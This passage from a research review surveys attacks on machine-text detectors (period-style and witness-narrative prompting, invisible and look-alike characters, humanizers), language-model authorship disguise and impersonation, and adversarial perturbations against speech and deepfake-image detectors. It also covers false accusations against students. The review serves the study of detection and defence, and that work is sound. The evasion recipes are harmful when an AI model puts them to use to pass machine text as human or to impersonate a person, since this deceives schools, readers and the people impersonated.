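Galat and Rizoiu conclude from these results that an attack survives retraining if it moves text away from the detector's training data, and fails if it moves text towards that data. They limit this claim to particular kinds of departure, such as period style, because moving away was often not enough in their own experiments. For example, the retrained detector caught all of the text in clipped "caveman" English, even though that style is far from ordinary prose.

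Even period style may not be a departure from the detector's training data. Bevendorff and colleagues report that 7,300 of the 9,101 human texts in the 2025 training data, or 80%, were nineteenth-century fiction. The data also included 7,397 passages that language models wrote to continue the same novels. Galat and Rizoiu took human texts from this collection but used their own machine texts, none of which were in a period style. Their detector may therefore have seen old-fashioned prose only with the label "human". If so, the attack worked because it resembled the detector's human examples, which is the opposite of their explanation.

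This account also fits the fix's failure, since adding more old books to the human texts would make the problem worse. It is not certain, though, because the researchers used a matched sample of the human texts, which may have contained less fiction than the full collection.

The failure of direct imitation seems to support Galat and Rizoiu, but they told Claude to copy the passages' imperfections. The detector had been trained on machine texts with deliberate imperfections, so it may have caught the imitations by recognising that habit. One unsuccessful set of instructions also can't show that every imitation would fail. Xu and colleagues trained models to recover human passages from paraphrases, and the models' rewrites evaded GPTZero and Pangram.

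A further experiment by Galat and Rizoiu separates the two explanations better. They tested Claude's texts on three detectors that had trained only on the 2025 contest data, with its machine-written imitations of old novels. These are the fool rates:

| Style of the machine text | Retrained detector with added period prose | Average of three contest-trained detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period style, refined | 84.6% | 19% |
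| W. G. Sebald | 79.8% | 9% |
| Period style, plain | 65.7% | 5% |
| Jorge Luis Borges | 9.5% | 37% |
| Stream of consciousness | 9% | 69% |
| "Caveman" English | 0.0% | 93% |

The contest-trained detectors caught most of the period texts, as expected if detection depends on having seen machine-written examples of a style. They missed most of the caveman and stream-of-consciousness texts, which the retrained detector caught. The obvious next defence is to train on both machine-written and genuine period prose.

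The contest's 2026 leaderboard, where a lower score means better evasion, gives little evidence that period style helps text evade detection. The refined period entry came ninth with 0.499. An entry that used the 2025 combination of translation and imperfections came third with 0.197, so the contest's detectors had apparently not learned to resist it. Tommasel and Rodriguez entered the same contest with SHADE, which they had trained against a smaller version of mdok.

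The main results on period style all come from one generator, one language and 20 topics. Galat and Rizoiu warn that so few topics leave wide margins of error. Repeated generations on the same topic add little independent evidence, and the contest's literary and historical topics may suit old-fashioned prose better than school essays or product reviews would.

### Using several detectors together

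The table suggests that a practical defence is to flag a text if either kind of detector flags it. On average, no more than 19% of the refined period texts could evade both, since that is the share that evades a contest-trained detector alone. None of the caveman texts could, because the retrained detector catches them all. Detectors trained on different data are more useful together than copies of the best one, which would all miss the same texts.

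Flagging a text when either detector flags it also produces more false positives. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the pair flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. Keeping the total at 1% may require stricter thresholds, which let more machine text through. Galat and Rizoiu's first retrained detector wrongly flagged up to 4% of human texts from the contest, so a pair that included it would already exceed 1%.

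An attacker can also look for a style that both kinds of detector miss. Galat and Rizoiu noticed that stream-of-consciousness texts escaped the retrained detector more often when the topic called for a story, so they had Claude turn every topic into the stream of consciousness of a named witness, such as a court lady or a young secretary. Of 300 such texts, 65% escaped the retrained detector and at least 97% escaped each of the contest-trained ones. Even if no two of the four detectors caught the same text, about 60% of the texts escaped them all. The entry that relied mainly on this style won the 2026 contest with a score of 0.144.

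Only 51% of the witness texts fooled GPT-5.4 when it acted as a judge, while nearly all of them fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments included no commercial detector. The style also failed on one topic, a music criticism essay, where the retrained detector caught all 14 attempts. Galat and Rizoiu think the story did not hide the structure of the argument. The method changes the kind of text as well as the wording, so an attacker who needs an essay or report may not be able to use it.

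## Attacking human text as well as machine text, 2026

In most tests of a detector's robustness, researchers attack only the machine texts and compare them with unedited human texts. But people also correct their own grammar, change the layout, paste in passages from web pages and ask a language model to polish the result. If an edit makes every text look more machine-like, the detector will seem to improve in a test that edits only the machine texts, because they become easier to tell from the human ones. In practice, the detector would wrongly flag more human texts, because people make the same edits.

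### Editing both sides

Shill and Nandi applied each attack to both human and machine text. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from RAID, and the same numbers from DetectRL, another 2024 benchmark. They rejected DetectRL's ready-made test sets after finding that a third of the "human" texts in one of them were machine-written. The nine detectors cover seven methods, because they ran Fast-DetectGPT with three scoring models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unedited human texts and kept it fixed throughout.

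The two versions of AUROC are

one-sided = P(S(m′) > S(h)) and two-sided = P(S(m′) > S(h′)),

where S is the detector's score, m′ a random attacked machine text, h an untouched human text and h′ an attacked one. These are the results on RAID when the attack inserts invisible zero-width spaces:

| Detector | AUROC before | One-sided | Two-sided | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
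| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

After the attack, log-likelihood flagged nearly every text, human or machine, even though its one-sided AUROC, the usual measure, rose to almost perfect. The attack moved human texts towards the machine end of the scale by 2.3 times the normal gap between the two classes, and machine texts by 1.4 times, so both ended up in almost the same place. RADAR's one-sided AUROC also rose, although the detector no longer flagged any text.

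Across both benchmarks, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack raised the one-sided AUROC. None produced a statistically significant gain when the human texts were attacked in the same way.

Switching Fast-DetectGPT from a smaller model to the larger pair of models that its developers recommend raised its AUROC on unedited RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854. But the switch also increased the share of human texts containing invisible characters that it flagged as machine-written, from 2% to 99.9%.

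These are worst cases, because RAID's version of the attack inserts so many invisible characters that no three-character sequence of the original survives. A writer might copy a few invisible characters from a web page, but not thousands. More ordinary edits caused few false positives. When Shill and Nandi changed capital letters, switched between British and American spelling, added spelling mistakes or inserted paragraph breaks, no detector flagged more than 2% of the human texts.

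Edits by another program were more likely to get human text flagged as machine-written. After a language model polished the human texts in DetectRL, each of the nine detectors flagged 5% to 14% of them. RADAR flagged 37% of human texts that had been machine-translated into another language and back, while the other eight detectors flagged almost none.

### What cleaning can undo

Creo and Pudasaini had suggested cleaning text before scoring it, but had not tested the idea. Shill and Nandi did so in four steps:

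1. Delete zero-width characters.
2. Replace look-alike letters with the Latin letters they imitate, using a table of 47 pairs.
3. Convert the remaining characters to a standard Unicode form.
4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space.

This reversed the zero-width attack, restoring 97% of the documents exactly and bringing log-likelihood's false positive rate back down from 98.5% to 1.0%. Extra spaces were almost as easy to remove. Against look-alike letters, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector.

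The result for look-alike letters partly reflects the researchers' choice of table, which covers the characters that RAID's attack uses. The table reversed only 62% of the substituted characters on DetectRL. Unicode's own list of 1,861 pairs reversed 98%, but it also altered 15% of RAID's unedited documents and raised false positives for four of the nine detectors. For example, it can turn a look-alike capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

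Cleaning cannot reverse synonym substitution, because the altered text doesn't show what the original words were. On RAID, replacing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo as its scoring model from 69% to 22%. The two trained classifiers lost between a quarter and a third of their detections, with rates falling from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. Shill and Nandi describe these classifiers as nearly unaffected, which is true of their AUROC but not of their detection rates.

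Swapping in synonyms also made human texts look more human, so the attack caused almost no false accusations. Binoculars' AUROC fell to 0.67 when only machine texts were edited (one-sided), but only to 0.80 when human texts were edited too (two-sided). The one-sided figure is more relevant to evasion here, because a student who swaps synonyms is compared with classmates who have not. The two-sided figure applies if the whole class makes the same edit.

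Cleaning the text cannot undo paraphrasing either. On RAID, one pass through DIPPER raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors but lowered the detection rate of all nine by 3 to 23 percentage points. On DetectRL, however, the detection rate rose for five detectors, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

Since paraphrasing often makes text look more machine-like, Shill and Nandi also tried it as a defence. They paraphrased each suspect text five times and scored the paraphrases. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unattacked text fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases mostly had the paraphraser's style.

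### When a model rewrites a person's text

Baidya and colleagues found that light rewording makes machine text easier to detect, but they reworded only the machine text. They used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to reword 200 machine answers from each of two collections, then compared the results with unaltered human answers. AUROC rose in nine of ten tests. They say that it never fell, but their table shows a drop from 0.990 to 0.951 for one classifier. They did not test whether the same rewording would also make human answers look machine-written.

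Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, rewrote both kinds of text. They collected 1,800 human news articles, stories and web pages, and had four language models produce three more versions of each:

- a new text on the same topic;
- a rewrite of that machine text by the same model;
- a rewrite of the human original.

These are the shares flagged when the threshold allows 1% false positives on the human originals:

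| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older classifiers caught less than 3% in every column.

Perrone and Romano think a detector should catch rewritten human text, so they regard the last column as a failure. A school that allows students to polish their own work with a language model would also see a failure, but because the column would be a false positive rate 12 to 31 times higher than intended.

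The gap between the last two columns suggests that traces of the original writer survive a rewrite. But the models also changed the human texts more, shortening them to 80% of their original length on average, compared with 89% for machine texts, and altering more of the wording. The benchmark can't separate the effect of the original author from that of heavier rewriting.

The four models in ARB are small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used newer models to rewrite 38 passages published by US federal agencies in 2026. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so both tended to score the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite, even though the models had instructions to write stereotypical machine prose, full of hedges and words like "furthermore". Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options,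 did much better on the full set of 92 passages, with an AUROC of 0.943. But at its natural cut-off of 0.5, it called 24% of the human originals machine-written.

### Do humanized texts keep their facts?

Companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Public rankings score these programs on how well they evade detection and how closely the rewrite matches the original's overall meaning, but a changed date or name barely affects the meaning score.

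Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to check such details. They took 33 machine-written texts from the October 2026 round of a public ranking, and the rewrites by 11 commercial humanizers. A program listed the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in each original and searched for them in the rewrite. Twenty of the originals contained at least one such item.

Each humanizer changed or dropped something in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. Quoted phrases survived least often, and no humanizer kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word. These losses are less serious than the count suggests, because only 6 of the 15 were statements by named people. The other nine were phrases such as sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion. Counting only numbers and names, the humanizers still altered 11% to 58% of the texts that contained any.

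Commercial detectors rated one humanizer's output the most human, with an average score of 0.96, but that humanizer changed or dropped 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names. Evasion and accuracy were not reliably related across the 11 products, however. The two that were worst at evading detection still altered details in 55% and 45% of the texts.

A downloadable humanizer did better on a different set of texts, the federal passages. It lost at most 2.8% of numbers and 1.1% of names. But it reworded at least two-thirds of the quoted phrases, most of them statements by named people, although it was instructed to keep quotations unchanged.

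The checking program sometimes flagged changes wrongly and sometimes missed real ones. A second AI system reviewed a sample of 31 reported changes and agreed with 26, but no person checked them. The program missed errors when the right number appeared elsewhere in the text. For example, one rewrite turned "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", and the program counted the number as preserved because "second ride" appeared later. With only 20 texts per humanizer, the differences between products are uncertain, but the overall finding is fairly secure. Anyone who submits humanized text without checking it risks submitting false statements.

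### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence that machine-text detectors are unfair to second-language writers is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. One of the seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

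The usual explanation is that a smaller vocabulary makes writing more predictable. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, which greatly reduced the false flags. Simplifying the vocabulary in the American pupils' essays increased them. A second-language student could therefore have made an essay look more human to the detectors by having a machine edit it.

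According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that it found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Length does affect some detectors. When Shill and Nandi cut human texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of them as machine-written at a threshold meant to flag 1%, though Binoculars remained stable.

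Comparing two groups of writers also mixes the effect of language with differences in age, subject and task. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by running 13 public detectors on each document before and after a human editor had corrected it. The 135,389 documents were by second-language writers and came from a commercial editing service.

On documents from 2018 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT existed, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for log-rank. The extremes are weak evidence about bias, because the researchers converted every detector's scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them, which is a poor choice for some detectors. The study also had no comparison group of native speakers.

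Professional editing lowered the share flagged by the MAGE classifier from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. A writer who pays for editing therefore can't know whether it will make them more or less likely to be accused of using AI. One of the three researchers works for the editing service.

Similar errors occur in other languages. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on human-written Arabic articles fell from 99.2% to 95.3% after another model lightly polished them. Kirichenko found that removing the bold and italic markers from one Russian text, without changing a word, could turn a confident "machine" verdict into "human".

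### Commercial detectors

Shill and Nandi, Perrone and Romano, and Park and colleagues all left out commercial detectors, the kind schools mostly buy. Public detectors may be a poor guide to how commercial ones perform. Kirichenko cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which public detectors flagged up to 78% of human texts. Only one commercial detector could still catch machine text when false positives were limited to 0.5%.

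*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers in four subjects. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With a sample of that size, each detector's false positive rate is probably below about 1%.

After a language model improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of these older abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Once all the model-written versions had been put through a humanizer, neither detector flagged more than 4% of them.

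Karr and colleagues conclude that people who honestly use AI to edit their work run a higher risk of punishment than people who deliberately evade detection. That follows if a school permits this kind of editing, but the instructions were to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. They also did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense.

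Pangram flagged 15% of the unmodified recent abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Some of these abstracts were probably written with AI help, so the number of false positives is unknown. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry abstracts.

### People accused on a detector's word

In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used AI detectors in the 2024–25 school year, according to The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?*

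The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends partly on whether honest students polish their work with a language model. Suppose a school runs Binoculars on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. At the rates Shill and Nandi measured on DetectRL, it would flag 73 of the machine-written essays and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so about one flag in nine would be wrong. Now suppose the school allows polishing, and all 900 honest students do it. Binoculars would flag about 126 of their essays, and nearly two-thirds of all flags would fall on students who had followed the rules.

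Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received a zero in 2023 for a paper on which she had used Grammarly, a writing aid the university recommended. The Independent reports that the disciplinary process took six months and that she lost a scholarship because of the mark.

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, also received a zero after Turnitin rated his paper 100% AI-generated. Two other detectors rated it entirely human. Newby said he had written it himself with help from the university's tutors for students with learning and neurological disorders. A court reversed the punishment and ordered the university to clear his record, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Tan and Cheong write in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* that the court, in its January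 2026 decision, cited problems with both the basis of the university's finding and its appeal process.

Some people now alter their own writing to stop detectors from flagging it as AI-generated. Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities* describes the case of Lauren Jager, an applicant to doctoral programmes in chemistry. Several detectors classified her personal statement as almost entirely AI-generated, so she rewrote it in a less polished style until the scores fell. This is the same procedure as a query-based black-box evasion attack, except that the original text was human.

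An accused student who offers a favourable score from a second detector relies on the same kind of evidence as the accuser. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities examine drafts and revision histories and ask the student to explain the work. Some institutions have begun to use software that records how a text develops, though a student who kept no drafts would still have little evidence to offer.

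## Language models that disguise or imitate individual authors, 2024 to 2026

Mutant-X and similar programs disguised a writer's style by replacing single words, which left most of the sentence structure unchanged and often damaged the meaning. A language model can rewrite whole sentences and so change far more of the style, but it can also change the meaning, and the result may look machine-written.

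### Rebuilding sentences from keywords

The easiest way to use a language model as a disguise is to paste the text into a commercial service and ask for a rewrite, but the company may keep a copy. *JAMDEC* instead uses GPT2-XL, an open model small enough to run on the writer's own computer. GPT2-XL is too weak to paraphrase well by itself, so the method fixes what each sentence must contain and then checks the results:

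1. Pick keywords from the original sentence. One way is to choose the words that a language model finds hardest to predict, because a weak model would be likely to lose them.
2. Generate many sentences that contain the keywords and fit the text before them.
3. Discard sentences that are ungrammatical or that don't follow from the original. If none is left, keep the original sentence or alter it with simple rules.

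The second step is a beam search, as in HotFlip, and ranks each candidate sentence y by

P(y | x) + λ₁D(y, Y) + λ₂C(y).

P is the probability GPT2-XL assigns to candidate y given the preceding text x. D is higher when y differs from the already selected candidates Y, and C is higher when y contains more of the keywords. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance variety of style against content.

The researchers tested JAMDEC on blog posts and on essays from Brennan and colleagues' collection. On essays by ten writers, it lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of stylometric classifiers by 44 percentage points, compared with 19 for translation through German and French and 10 for Mutant-X. It gave no protection against a BERT-based classifier, whose accuracy rose by 3 points. On a set of texts by three writers, the much larger GPT-3.5 lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 23 points and JAMDEC by 11. That set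 contained only 27 texts, so the 12-point difference amounts to about three texts.

JAMDEC usually beat earlier methods on a score that averaged the fall in accuracy, a meaning score and a grammar score. But this average is a poor guide to anonymity, because a program that returned every text unchanged would hide nobody and could still score (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. JAMDEC's best result was also 0.67, and its others ranged from 0.48 to 0.66.

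JAMDEC can keep a sentence's keywords and still change its meaning. One original sentence warns that an ex with a grudge can do a lot of damage in a short time. JAMDEC's version keeps the words "grudge", "damage" and "short", but describes a "short sighted" ex who resents someone who damaged his life.

### Paraphrasing on request

Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to paraphrase texts by 25 reviewers and bloggers to hide who wrote them. They had trained a separate verifier to recognise each author's writing. The average F1 of the BERT-based verifiers fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4's paraphrases and to 0.50 after Llama's.

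Results for individual authors varied widely around these averages. Llama's paraphrases reduced the F1 for one film reviewer from 0.99 to 0.00, while GPT-4's paraphrases left another reviewer's F1 unchanged at 0.98. A statistical test suggested that with Llama the authors fell into separate groups, some well hidden and others hardly hidden, but the evidence for such groups was weak with GPT-4. A writer who relies on the average could therefore have almost no protection without knowing it.

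The researchers then identified the habit that most gave each author away, such as frequent dashes or exclamation marks, and told the model to change it. This lowered the F1 of a simpler verifier, built on hand-picked features, on GPT-4's rewrites by a further 0.02 for business reviews, 0.07 for film reviews and 0.13 for blogs. Llama's results improved slightly on two collections and got worse on the third. The method requires hundreds of the author's own texts to train a verifier that finds the habit.

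Shokri and colleagues did not measure whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. They acknowledge that Llama may have hidden authors better because it changed more of the content.

### Attacking a verification model

Alperin and colleagues did measure meaning. They attacked a verification model built on BigBird, a neural network designed for long texts, using fan fiction by 1,595 authors and tweets by 129 celebrities. Each text was about 250 words, so each celebrity text combined many tweets. The test texts were new to the verifier, but their authors had all appeared in its training data.

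The team rewrote texts with PEGASUS, a summarisation model; DIPPER, the paraphraser used against machine-text detectors; and Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model given several kinds of instruction. An attack succeeds if the verifier no longer matches the rewritten text to another text by the same author.

| Rewriter | Success, fan fiction | BERTScore | Success, tweets | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
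| PEGASUS | 6% | 0.79 | – | – |
| DIPPER | 80% | 0.77 | 54% | 0.75 |
| Mistral, simple request | 23% | 0.73 | 90% | 0.63 |
| Mistral, told to limit its changes | 83% | 0.77 | 92% | 0.63 |
| Mistral, told to vary many aspects of style | 57% | 0.70 | 92% | 0.65 |

On fan fiction, the strongest attack scored about as well as DIPPER for preserving meaning. On tweets, DIPPER succeeded only 54% of the time, but its output was much closer to the original, as measured by BERTScore, than that of any attack that succeeded at least 90% of the time. Two attacks reached the highest success rate, 92%. One of them had a ROUGE score of only 0.21, so few of the original word sequences survived, even though Mistral had instructions to limit its changes.

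A rewrite can get a respectable score and still omit or change details. In one original sentence, Harry Potter confronts the Dark Lord, and a burst of light makes Voldemort and his followers vanish. The version by the strongest fan-fiction attack leaves out the light and the followers and ends with "the enemy's demise". Similar changes to a whistleblower's letter could remove a witness or turn a disappearance into a death.

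When Alperin and colleagues paraphrased randomly chosen parts of each document, the attack did not defeat the verifier until they had changed about 50% to 60% of the text. The attack might need fewer changes if it targeted the most revealing passages, but they left that to future work.

### Imitating a chosen author

For impersonation, Alperin and colleagues took the five most prolific fan-fiction authors as targets and rewrote stories by hundreds of other people to match them. They used two methods:

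- **Style transfer.** A system called STRAP paraphrases the target's stories, which removes much of their style, and then trains a GPT-2 model to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. Given a paraphrase of somebody else's story, the trained model writes it in the target's style.
- **Retrieval.** Mistral receives passages from the target's stories, works out a description of the style and applies it to the other person's text. This requires no training.

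These are the success rates for each target:

| Target author | Style transfer | Retrieval, all the target's stories | Retrieval, three stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| C | 52% | 75% | 79% |
| D | 11% | 48% | 46% |
| E | 77% | 42% | 59% |
| Average | 44% | 51% | 61% |

Alperin and colleagues give 78% as their best result. It apparently comes from a further test, in which retrieval used a single story by author E, although the table has a slightly higher figure for author C. The single-story results may reflect a mix-up in the paper, because for four of the five authors they are within one percentage point of the style-transfer results, and two such different methods are unlikely to agree so closely. The averages are a better guide than the 78% figure, which is the success rate for one favourable target.

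Impersonation is harder than obfuscation because the text has to match one particular style. The rewriting model's own stylistic patterns help with obfuscation by replacing the original author's, but an impersonator has to suppress them and reproduce someone else's from a few samples. Verification is also easier to fool than attribution, since the verifier compares the text only with the target's writing. To fool an attribution model, the imitation would have to resemble the target's writing more than any other candidate's.

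The published examples suggest that imitation also loses more of the original meaning. Both methods changed the events of one passage, in which a character begins to get up and Chix's wings knock him down. In the style-transfer version, Chix falls instead. The retrieval version is a first-person account, full of slang, in which the wings "almost" knock the narrator over. Alperin and colleagues report that the meaning scores of Mistral and a larger related model were within 0.05 of each other, but this comparison doesn't show how much meaning either model preserved.

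They did not try to impersonate the celebrities, because a language model may already have learned a famous person's style from the web. That would have made the attack look more effective than it would be against an ordinary person.

### Rewriting student posts

Universities often cannot release students' forum posts for research, even after removing names. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, therefore tried to rewrite each post so that it still sounded like a student, but less like that particular student. Their system, SEAMS, works in four steps:

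1. Summarise the content of the post as bullet points, and record its structure as a template with the academic content removed.
2. Find 20 posts in a similar style and divide them into five groups, with no student in more than one group.
3. Have a language model write five versions of the post from the same summary and template, each imitating a different group.
4. Average the style vectors of the five versions, add a little random noise, and release the version closest to the result.

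With this grouping, any one student's habits can influence only one of the five versions. SEAMS borrows this idea from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a release reveals about any one person, but does not offer its formal guarantee.

To test it, Li and colleagues gave an attacker other posts by every student and had it rank all the students as possible authors of a rewritten post. The score for each post is 1 divided by the true author's rank, so first place scores 1, second scores 0.5 and hundredth scores 0.01. The table shows the average score divided by the average expected from random ranking, so a value of 1 would mean that the attacker did no better than chance. The stylometric attacker used hand-picked features, while the other two compared learned vectors, one from a model of writing style and the other from LUAR.

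| Posts | Stylometric attacker | Style vectors | LUAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University forum, original | 6.2 | 10.2 | 70.3 |
| University forum, SEAMS | 5.9 | 7.9 | 35.5 |
| University forum, paraphrase | 4.1 | 2.6 | 21.2 |
| Stanford online courses, original | 15.3 | 88.1 | 200.1 |
| Stanford online courses, SEAMS | 11.4 | 35.7 | 87.6 |
| Stanford online courses, paraphrase | 10.5 | 27.6 | 53.6 |
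| Stack Exchange, original | 31.4 | 22.9 | 123.5 |
| Stack Exchange, SEAMS | 12.4 | 9.5 | 55.4 |
| Stack Exchange, paraphrase | 9.6 | 4.3 | 30.0 |

SEAMS roughly halved LUAR's advantage, but LUAR still did 35 to 88 times better than chance. These ratios are large partly because chance is low with thousands of candidates. On the university forum, which had 6,231 candidates, random ranking would give an average score of about 0.0015, so LUAR's average fell from roughly 0.11 to 0.05. The stylometric attacker's small loss on that forum is within the variation between repeated runs.

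An ordinary paraphrase by the same language model hid students' identities better than SEAMS did in every test. SEAMS deliberately keeps more of the students' style so that the posts remain realistic and useful for training educational software, but this weakens anonymity. In 67% of judgements, human readers found that the SEAMS version sounded more like the original author than the paraphrase did.

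Some of the remaining risk comes from what people write about. Li and colleagues ran another test in which the candidates were all students with similar styles, and added an attacker that compared posts mainly by meaning. On Stack Exchange, rewriting with SEAMS reduced LUAR's performance from 12.5 times chance to 7.3, but reduced the meaning-based attacker's only from 14.9 to 14.2. People tend to post repeatedly about the same subjects, so a rewrite that preserves the content can still help identify them.

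### Invisible and look-alike characters

The character tricks used against machine-text detectors also affect stylometry. A program that counts function words will miss "the" if the word contains an invisible character or a Cyrillic letter.

Dilworth (2026), in *StegoStylo*, added invisible characters to one word after another and concluded that altering 33% of the words was enough to hide the author. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) gives a threshold of 37.5% for look-alike letters. Each figure comes from a single sentence, the first of nine words and the second of eight, so both thresholds amount to three altered words and neither is a reliable estimate for longer texts such as a letter or an essay.

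The verification program used in *StegoStylo* was unreliable even on unaltered text. It gave a genuine sample by Eric Hughes a score of 0.51 for Hughes and 0.84 for another writer. An investigator could also remove the characters from the text, and finding them would show that someone had tampered with it.

### Hiding the person can reveal the machine

Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, studied what happens when some language models disguise or imitate an author and another tries to verify who wrote the text. They tested four models on speeches by American presidents, posts from the question-and-answer site Quora, and essays by ordinary people. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best verifier, at 89% accuracy, so they used it to judge the others' texts.

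When DeepSeek-V3 disguised the texts, o3-mini still linked them to the author's original writing 51% to 57% of the time, depending on the collection. When Gemini 2.0 imitated the authors, the figure was 71% to 89%. In these tests, the models also received details about the author, such as a name or field of study, which generally helped imitation and made disguise less effective. This effect was especially strong for the presidents, probably because the models had already learned the presidents' way of speaking.

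Nguyen and colleagues then alternated the two tasks for five rounds. In each round, one model imitated the author and another disguised the result, which became the starting point for the next imitation. Each imitation recovered some of the author's style, but less as the rounds went on. Speeches about elections, war and jobs also became generic and repetitive, so some of the apparent anonymity came from losing content. The researchers measured changes in wording and predictability but did not ask people whether the meaning survived.

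They also ran every version through GPTZero. The first imitations often scored as the most human, particularly for the speeches, while the disguised texts consistently scored as machine-like. Imitating the author again made the text look somewhat more human, but less so each time. After the second round, GPTZero generally classified the Quora posts and essays as machine-written.

A language model's rewrite can therefore hide who wrote a text while revealing that a machine was involved. Tests by Perrone and Romano and by Karr and colleagues showed that the strength of this effect depends on the rewriter and the detector.

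How much this matters depends on the writer's situation. Learning that a language model wrote the final wording does little to help an employer identify a whistleblower. But a student submitting anonymous feedback, or a reviewer on a site that removes machine-written posts, could end up with no readers if the model's use is detected.

Imitating another person might both hide the author and pass as human writing, since it replaces the author's style with a human one instead of the model's default. The GPTZero scores of the first imitations offer some support for this. STRAP's training also resembles that of Xu and colleagues' models, which evaded GPTZero and Pangram. But impersonation succeeds less often than obfuscation, and a convincing imitation could direct suspicion at an innocent person. Alperin and colleagues left tests with machine-text detectors to future work, so their results don't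 show whether the successful imitations would also have passed as human.

Manual disguise largely avoids the conflict, since most detectors in the 2025 Voight-Kampff contest still accepted hand-disguised essays as human.

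## Attacks on the pixels and sound of deepfakes, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can slightly change every number in an image or recording, each in the direction given by the gradient, which is impossible with words. Together, these changes are called a perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this for sound by attacking DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and searched for a quiet perturbation δ that made the network output exactly the chosen phrase. The search minimises

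‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t),

where x is the recording, t the chosen phrase, ℓ a measure of how far the network is from transcribing t, and c the balance between the two terms. The program also caps the loudness of δ and lowers the cap each time it succeeds.

The attack worked on every pair of recording and phrase. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its peak was about 3% as high. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, and speech as silence. The attack was white-box, and the researchers fed the files to the network without playing them through a loudspeaker.

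DeepSpeech does not detect synthetic speech, but the same kind of attack can be used on speech deepfake detectors because they are also neural networks that take a waveform as input.

### Fake photographs

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked detectors of computer-generated images. Their main target was trained on images from a single generator but also recognised images from ten others, with an AUROC of about 0.95.

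Their first attempt ran into the rounding problem that defeats gradient attacks on words. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the changes were so small that saving the picture removed them. This is easy to solve for images, because moving a colour value to the next whole number makes no visible difference.

The researchers therefore limited each change to one step and looked for the smallest number of pixels to alter. They set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of real images. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the fake images pass as real, and changing 4% made 90% pass. They also tried several other attacks:

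| Attack | Access to the detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
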